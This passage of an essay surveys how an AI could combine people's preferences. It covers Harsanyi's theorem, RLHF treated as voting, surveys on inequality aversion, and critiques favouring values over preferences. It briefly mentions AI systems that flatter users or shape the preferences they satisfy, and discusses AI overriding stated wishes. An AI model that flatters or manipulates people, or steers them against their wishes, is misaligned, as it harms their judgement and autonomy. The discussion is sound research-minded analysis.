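3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI. If some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the AI prefers the first.

It follows that the AI must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

with every weight above zero. The AI's preferences can no longer go in a circle.

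The theorem also rules out some attractive ideas about equality. Suppose one plan tosses a coin to decide whether Anna gets a life worth 1 and Ben one worth 0, or the other way round. Another plan gives each of them a life worth 0.45 for certain. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. An AI that gives unequal outcomes a lower score might still choose the second plan, against both their wishes. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that an AI's utility function shouldn't contain a separate term for equality. It argues that our intuitions about equality are about sharing out good things, and may mislead us about sharing out utility.

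Someone who thinks unequal outcomes are bad in themselves can reply that the third assumption is too strong. Both people like their chances before the toss, but afterwards one of them has a life worth nothing. The theorem does allow people to care about equality, since their own utility functions can include it.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The plain sum, which was higher for life B, and the rescaled sum, which was higher for life A, are both weighted sums that satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Even giving everyone a weight of 1 has no meaning until we decide what one unit of utility is for each person.

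These sums also may not add up wellbeing at all, an objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark that Greaves (2017) describes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities record which gambles people accept. Anna's choices between lotteries might put Mia's life three quarters of the way up from Carl's to Ryan's only because Anna is cautious, even if it is only halfway between them in how well it went for her. Adding up her utilities would then exaggerate how good Mia's life is for her.

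*Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) generalises Harsanyi's theorem to people and groups who have no settled preference between some options. An AI therefore wouldn't need to fill every gap in Anna's preferences before combining them with Ben's, but it would still need some way of comparing the preferences they do have.

### Imagining being someone else

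Despite Arrow's doubts, some comparisons between people seem obvious. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the difference between them was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream. The first comparison is about levels of wellbeing and the second is about units. The choice between lives A and B requires a comparison of units, to tell whether the forty gain more from B than the sixty lose.

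In 1953 Harsanyi suggested a way to make such comparisons, which later writers developed into the theory of extended preferences. While an ordinary preference ranks lives for oneself, an extended preference ranks living one life as a person with certain tastes against living another life as a different person with different tastes. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define extended preferences roughly as preferences over situations whose description includes people's preferences.

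Here is how an extended preference could fix the units. We offer Chloe two lotteries. In the first, she has an equal chance of being one of the sixty or one of the forty, with their tastes, and lives life A. In the second, she has the same chances but lives life B. If she prefers the second lottery, then by her extended preferences:

½ × U(60, B) + ½ × U(40, B) > ½ × U(60, A) + ½ × U(40, A)

U(40, B) − U(40, A) > U(60, A) − U(60, B)

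So one of the forty gains more from life B than one of the sixty loses, and we have compared two people's preferences on a single scale.

But this scale reflects only Chloe's preferences. Ben might imagine the same people and prefer the first lottery, perhaps because he values the contentment of the sixty more. We would then have to combine different people's extended preferences, which is the original problem again. In another paper, Greaves and Lederman argue that a version of Arrow's theorem applies to extended preferences too, and recommend methods that break his last condition. They think the concept of extended preferences makes more sense than many philosophers have supposed, but still don't consider it a promising way to explain comparisons of wellbeing.

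Collecting extended preferences would also require different questions from the completed-life survey, which asked people what life they would prefer for themselves. That wording can be read in two ways. Anna, who hates touring, might reject Mia's life if she imagines living it with her own tastes, but accept it if she imagines loving folk music as Mia did. An AI that confused the two kinds of answer could mistake Anna's dislike of touring for evidence that Mia had a bad life.

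### What RLHF does when people disagree

Developers who use RLHF often pool many people's choices and train one model to score outputs, without deciding how to compare one person's choices with another's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when people's choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but doesn't appear in the training data, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or whether the instructions were to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

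In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The standard method assumes noisy rationality, so it converts that 80% into a utility advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, for leaving the grant out. It treats two groups with firm and opposite preferences as one kind of person with a moderate preference and some random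 error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a separate score for each option, this method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. They also show that this is equivalent to replacing each person's utilities with percentiles and averaging those. The method is therefore another kind of rescaling, one that uses only the order of each person's options, not how far apart they are.

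The resulting order still matches average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. In the Pell Grant example they don't, because income affects how people feel about that topic far more than how they feel about other topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. They don't conclude that adding utilities is always better, because giving most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose having the model learn a range of possible scores for each output, so developers can at least see where hidden differences matter.

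Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what researchers have since learned by treating this kind of training as a form of voting. One problem is that near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose a hundred people rank three lives:

- 35 rank A first, then B, then C.
- 25 rank A first, then C, then B.
- 40 rank B first, then C, then A.

Life A wins 60% of its comparisons with life B and 60% with life C. B wins 40% against A and 75% against C, an average of 57.5%, so A ranks first by average win rate. Then we add a copy of C in which the person's dog is brown instead of black. People are evenly split between the two versions and otherwise rank the copy as they rank C. A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to (40 + 75 + 75)/3, or about 63%, so B now ranks first. This would be a real risk if a language model wrote the life stories, because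 it might produce fifty versions of one life and two of another.

One remedy in the survey is to give less weight to options that resemble many others. If the two versions of C share the weight of one life, B's average falls back to 57.5%. However, someone has to decide which lives count as similar. Two nurses' lives might seem alike to one person but very different to another because only one of the nurses has children.

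People can also change the result by lying. After we add the copy, the 35 people who rank B second could pretend to rank it last. B's average would then drop to 40%, and A, their favourite, would win.

Developers often take a majority vote on each comparison before training, and treat the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leads to a different voting rule, named after Copeland, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Under this rule, life A comes first with or without the extra copy of C. Taking majority votes before training can therefore change which life an AI favours.

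The guarantees of either rule can also fail when a model has to generalise. A real model works out scores from features that many lives share, rather than giving each life its own score. Fitting the majority of comparisons may then distort the score of a particular life. In some cases the model even ranks an option that everyone prefers below the alternative. This failure seems especially relevant to lives, because no AI could collect comparisons for every life it might need to judge.

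Some newer methods don't use scores. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, such that no other option or lottery can be expected to beat it by majority preference. For Anna, Ben and Chloe, it gives each life a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this kind of lottery. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person makes one comparison, it has about the best possible guarantee against choosing options with very low total utility. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and some decisions, such as whether a town builds a music school, can't be divided according to the probabilities. If the AI used the lottery to give personal advice, Anna would often get advice that suited Ben or Chloe.

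If people split evenly between two lives, they may all be indifferent, or there may be two groups with strong and opposite preferences. One choice per person can't distinguish these cases, but under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. A developer who knew all this would still have to decide how to combine the preferences. If one policy gives two people 2 units of utility each and another gives them 3 and 1, the sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the equal policy by 4 to 3.

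Developers can also train separate models for different groups or individuals. That makes sense for advice about Anna's own career, but it doesn't determine what the town should build. Some critics think people should negotiate shared standards for such decisions instead of combining their preferences.

### Choosing for a society without knowing one's place

Another approach is to ask people how they want to balance one person's life against another's. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 study that asked this of 300 people in the United Kingdom, selected to reflect the population in age, sex and politics. Participants read about five people whose careers, relationships and fitness ranged from excellent to very poor, and typically rated these people's life satisfaction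 at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

Participants then made two kinds of decision:

- In a medical decision about their own life, they could have the middle of three lives for certain, or take a gamble on the better one that might leave them with the worse one.
- As a policymaker, they could give everyone the middle life, or choose a policy that gave some people the better life and others the worse one. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know which group they would be in.

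The chance of the worse life, or the share of people who would get it, started at one half. If a participant kept refusing, it fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually to 1 in a million.

If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is p, she minds the loss (1 − p)/p times as much as she values the gain. For gambles with their own lives, people's median ratio was 2.2, which corresponds to refusing at 1 in 2 and accepting at 1 in 5. For policies that didn't involve death, the median was 6.1 for each choice, which corresponds to refusing at 1 in 5 and accepting at 1 in 10. Across all the choices that didn't involve death, 79% of people were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. The researchers report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, but they label this figure "greater than or equal to" in their table, so it may include ties.

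Someone who cared only about her own prospects would give the same answer to both kinds of question, because the policy is a gamble for her when she doesn't know her place. The typical answers imply that people would accept a 1 in 5 chance of the worse life for themselves but reject a policy that gave everyone that gamble. This seems to conflict with Harsanyi's third assumption. The difference can't be explained by extra life satisfaction being worth less to people who already have plenty, since that would affect both kinds of decision.

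However, Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful when choosing for others because they don't know how much risk others would accept. In that case, the conflict with Harsanyi might disappear if people could discuss the policy first. The two kinds of question also had different settings, one medical and one political, and the personal questions always came first. An experiment that varied the setting and the order would show how much of the gap comes from a dislike of inequality.

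Aversion to inequality had almost no correlation with political views (−0.05). The true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.17 and 0.07, so a strong link is unlikely. The researchers suggest that political loyalties affect people's answers less when the question is about life satisfaction than when it is about money. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to combine preferences using principles that most people could accept.

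The researchers calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, which has an average of 7.45. This level was 6.53 when they averaged people's utilities for society, and 5.69 when they used the median person's. To combine the utilities, they divided each person's by its standard deviation over the current British distribution. They describe this as giving everyone equal voting power, but accept that the choice of reference distribution needs more thought. The figures also depend on how people understand tiny probabilities. The four gaps they had calculated between the actual average and the equally good level ranged from 0.46 to 1.76 points. When they assumed that people exaggerate tiny probabilities about as much as in an earlier study, the gaps shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74.

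### How many people there should be

All these methods assume that the same people exist whatever the AI decides. Some decisions, such as whether to help people have larger families, also change who will exist. Suppose one future has 10 million people with a utility of 8 each, and another has 20 million with a utility of 5 each. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 100 million against 80 million. Everyone agrees that a life worth 8 is better than a life worth 5, but we can't tell from people's preferences about their own lives whether to use the average or the total.

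The total isn't well defined until someone chooses a zero point for utility. With a fixed population, subtracting 3 from everyone's utility lowers every total by the same amount and changes no decision. Here the populations differ in size, so the first total falls to 50 million and the second to 40 million, and the smaller population now has the higher total. Each person's choices, including choices between lotteries, fit the new numbers exactly as well as the old ones.

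An AI could look for the zero point on a scale of how good lives are by asking people which lives they would consider worse than never having been born. This differs from asking which of two lives they would prefer, or how much they fear death. Even if everyone agreed on the answer, someone could still see no reason to create more people whose lives would be well worth living.

Researchers could also ask people directly how many people they want there to be. Their answers would be preferences about the world rather than about their own lives, and an AI would have to combine those too. The people with the most at stake couldn't answer, because whether they ever exist depends on the decision.

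## Should an AI aim at satisfying preferences at all?

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target for an AI, even one that could elicit, complete and combine everyone's. The target is a common one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never defined or described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% may be high because they chose from papers that cite four influential works, most of which describe training AI on people's comparisons.

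*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but that an AI shouldn't treat satisfying them as its goal.

### What a choice leaves out

Suppose Anna chooses Ryan's life over Mia's. She might admire his service to his congregation, want the six extra years, or think her parents would be proud of a pastor. An AI that recorded only her choice could not distinguish between these reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls preference a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without describing either. Health, honesty and humour are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. People's reasons for a choice usually involve thick concepts.

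Those reasons matter when an AI has to predict what Anna would want in a new case. A third story might describe a hospice chaplain who dies at 62. Anna may well prefer the chaplain's life to Mia's if she chose Ryan's life for the service, but she will prefer Mia's if she chose Ryan's for the extra years.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that choices reflect values but also impulses, addictions and pressure from other people. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her family. Kanwal and Tran point out that the pressure could also come from an AI that shapes the preferences it satisfies.

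### Lives with no common scale

Some of Anna's values may have no common measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who could stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may know exactly what is good and bad about each option and still be unable to call either one better or both equally good. Thinking about it more might not settle the choice, as it might if the preference were only partly formed.

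The paper models a decision in three steps. Anna first evaluates the two lives separately by each thing she cares about. Perhaps Mia's is better for creativity, and Ryan's for companionship and length. She then tries to commensurate these evaluations, that is, to combine them into one ranking, which may leave some lives unranked. Finally she decides, and in a survey she has to pick a life even if she couldn't rank them. The survey records only this last step, so an AI could mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference. A set of utility functions could leave the two lives unranked, but it wouldn't show what attracted her to each.

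A defender of utility functions can reply that a money pump also works on incomplete preferences. Say Anna can't rank Mia's life against Ryan's, even when Ryan's comes with an extra $10,000 a year. She starts with the richer version of Ryan's life. Someone offers to swap it for Mia's life, and then to swap Mia's life for Ryan's without the extra money. Anna has no reason to refuse either trade, but if she accepts both, she ends up with Ryan's life and $10,000 a year less than she started with.

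*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Thornley and Petersen on how to avoid this. Anna only has to refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up, so she would keep Mia's life. Incomplete preferences therefore needn't make her exploitable, but her choices would depend on what she was offered earlier.

The paper accepts that a single scale works well for narrower decisions. People buying groceries or planning a trip readily weigh cost against quality, or time against comfort, and an AI can reasonably learn a reward function from their choices. The paper objects to extending this method to an assistant that helps someone across her whole life.

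### Standards for an adviser

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should meet standards suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. It argues that developers already do this, though they don't describe it that way. In RLHF, raters usually judge how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful, so their ratings reflect what they think makes a good reply rather than what they want for themselves.

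A general assistant would be judged against the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life. It respects the values behind her requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them.

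Suppose Anna asks about a job that pays a third more but will probably shorten her life by several years. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences could use the average trade-off from the completed-life survey to calculate that she should turn it down. A good adviser would tell her what the job is likely to do to her health, ask what she wants the money for, and leave the decision to her. Even if she once picked the longer of two lives in a survey, her choice doesn't give an AI permission to steer her away from the job. It also leaves out people like Melanie and the congregation, who have a stake in how Ryan lives.

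The two approaches are closer than they first appear, since the paper accepts that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. The assistant's role determines what it may do with those preferences.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the people affected should negotiate these standards. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favour it, but a fair agreement might still give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, Anna, Ben and Chloe could agree that their town will fund the music school, the hall and the childcare in turn, without agreeing on which life is best. If people can't agree, the paper suggests using standards they would hypothetically accept or, where one person's use hardly affects anyone else, giving them separate AIs.

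As with coherent extrapolated volition, people can't easily check an AI's prediction of what they would accept. Real agreements can also be bad. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal, but objects that negotiators with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a floor of properties that no AI may violate, even though this would rule out many preferences people actually have, and someone would have to decide where to set the floor.

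### Values with more structure than a ranking

Edelman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want AI systems and institutions to use what they call thick models of value. They think rankings contain too little information, and that written principles are too loose. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. A thick model restricts what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, much as grammar restricts sentences without determining what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

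- Limit what values can be about, for instance by leaving out things people want only as a means to something else.
- Connect each value or norm to real situations or practices.
- Test its fitness, for instance by whether it still seems good from many people's points of view.
- Require it to improve on an earlier value. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the other person may explain when to favour each.

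Such a model could record that Anna values her health because it lets her be there for her family. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks someone what she means by health and learns that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The completed-life survey can't make this distinction because it treats every extra year alike.

However, a model that leaves out things people want only as a means would leave out wealth, Edelman and colleagues' example of such a thing. Income is half of the survey's main trade-off. The AI would instead record what Anna wants money for, such as her mother's care. That is more informative, but the AI would still need to know how many years of her own life Anna would give up for better care, which is a preference.

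### How researchers elicit and check such values

The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, which *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) introduced. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to do it because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they looked for ways she could talk to mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

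The interviewer turns each answer into a "values card". Participants then judge whether someone in a given situation would become wiser by moving from one card to another. Each link in the resulting graph connects a card to one that people consider wiser for that situation. An algorithm uses the links to find the cards the group as a whole considers wisest.

A summary of the research, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, reports a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't win. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had defined who counted as an expert.

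An interviewer could likewise ask Anna what she paid attention to in Mia's and Ryan's stories. Her card might read "whether other people can rely on me". But her approval would be weak evidence that the card was right, since she had just helped to write it. Participants in the trial said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them, but they could have formed a value during the interview instead of discovering one. A stricter check would be to repeat the interview a month later with a different language model, then test whether the card predicted Anna's choices between new lives. Judgements about which card is wiser are also pairwise comparisons, so a group's judgements could form a cycle, as majority votes can.

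Edelman and colleagues leave open whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI the way people would want, and how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation. They say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Do preferences over whole lives look far enough ahead?

A different criticism of preferences is that AI developers collect them too soon. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a narrow focus on what users prefer immediately, with too little attention to later consequences. It reviews evidence that AI can help at first but later harm people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control over their lives. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, for example, AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. An AI that flatters someone after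 a quarrel may comfort her while making her less willing to repair the relationship. Someone rating a single reply can't see either of these harms.

Companies that run recommender systems have already tried to consider longer-term effects, but they have mostly measured whether people keep using the product, which people also do when they are addicted to it.

Preferences over whole lives partly meet this demand. Someone comparing Mia's life with Ryan's considers more than seventy years at once, and the stories include the consequences. If flattery would lead Anna to a lonelier life that she would reject, an AI with her life preferences has a reason not to flatter her. But the AI would have to know that flattery leads there, and Denton and colleagues point out that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because so much else affects people. Measuring the outcomes could also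 require intrusive monitoring. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes collecting minimal information from people who opt in. It adds that training for engagement, the usual alternative, also affects people's long-term outcomes, but nobody audits them.

The completed-life stories also leave out much of what worries Denton and colleagues. Readers don't learn whether Ryan could still think through a hard decision without help. Researchers could easily add this, but a story about one person can't show harm to a whole society, such as when people who get their answers from AI contribute less to shared knowledge. Readers also take only about two minutes to judge each pair, however long the lives are.

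The life a person prefers may not be the one with the most well-being. Anna could choose a hard life of caring for her mother over an easier one. Denton and colleagues count meaning and purpose as part of well-being, so the harder life might do well by their standard too, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How a preference theorist could reply

Someone who still wants an AI to aim at satisfying preferences can argue that it can learn the reasons behind them by asking about enough options. If Anna wants money only for her mother's care, she should stop wanting it in a story where the care costs nothing. If she puts her career first only because of family pressure, she should choose differently in a story where her family never finds out.

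Edelman and colleagues partly concede this when they say that preferences could encode reasons only if they covered impractically many possible situations. They also argue that choosing which situations to compare requires a theory of value. To find out whether Anna values integrity, a researcher must already know to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind. That seems right, but a theory that suggests the questions needn't determine the answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore practical. An AI could learn Anna's reason by asking her one question, or infer it from many choices.

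The preference theorist can also aim at informed preferences, meaning what Anna would want if she knew the relevant facts. This corrects factual mistakes, but facts alone may not change the preferences of someone who has adapted to having few options. A woman whose family never let her work might know everything about Mia's career and still not want it. Anyone who calls her preference distorted needs a standard that doesn't come from her preferences. Edelman and colleagues make the same objection to every method of "laundering" preferences, including deciding what counts as full information.

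The theorist might accept her preference as it stands, because overriding it risks paternalism. If an AI overrides what people want for the sake of their well-being, someone has to decide what well-being is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should support human flourishing. It raises the questions of when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing, but leaves both open. Denton and colleagues reject any single fixed conception of welfare and want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

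*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* proposes letting people choose a mode in which the AI pushes back, see its reasons, and override it. The paper admits that this doesn't remove all paternalism. But it brings the proposal much closer to the preference theorist's position, because if Anna can switch off the pushback whenever she likes, her preferences ultimately determine how the AI advises her.

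Finally, researchers would have to learn values and standards from the same people whose preferences are only partly formed. Anna may never have thought about what makes a good adviser, or whether she values honesty for its own sake or for the trust it creates. If a survey question can lead her to form a preference, an interview can do the same with a value. The critics' approach may still have an advantage if people have more practice weighing reasons than comparing whole lives. As a nurse, Anna has often had to decide how much to tell a frightened patient, but she has never had to choose between being a folk singer and being a pastor. Researchers could test this by asking people about both their values and their choices between lives twice, a month apart and in different words, to see which answers changed more.
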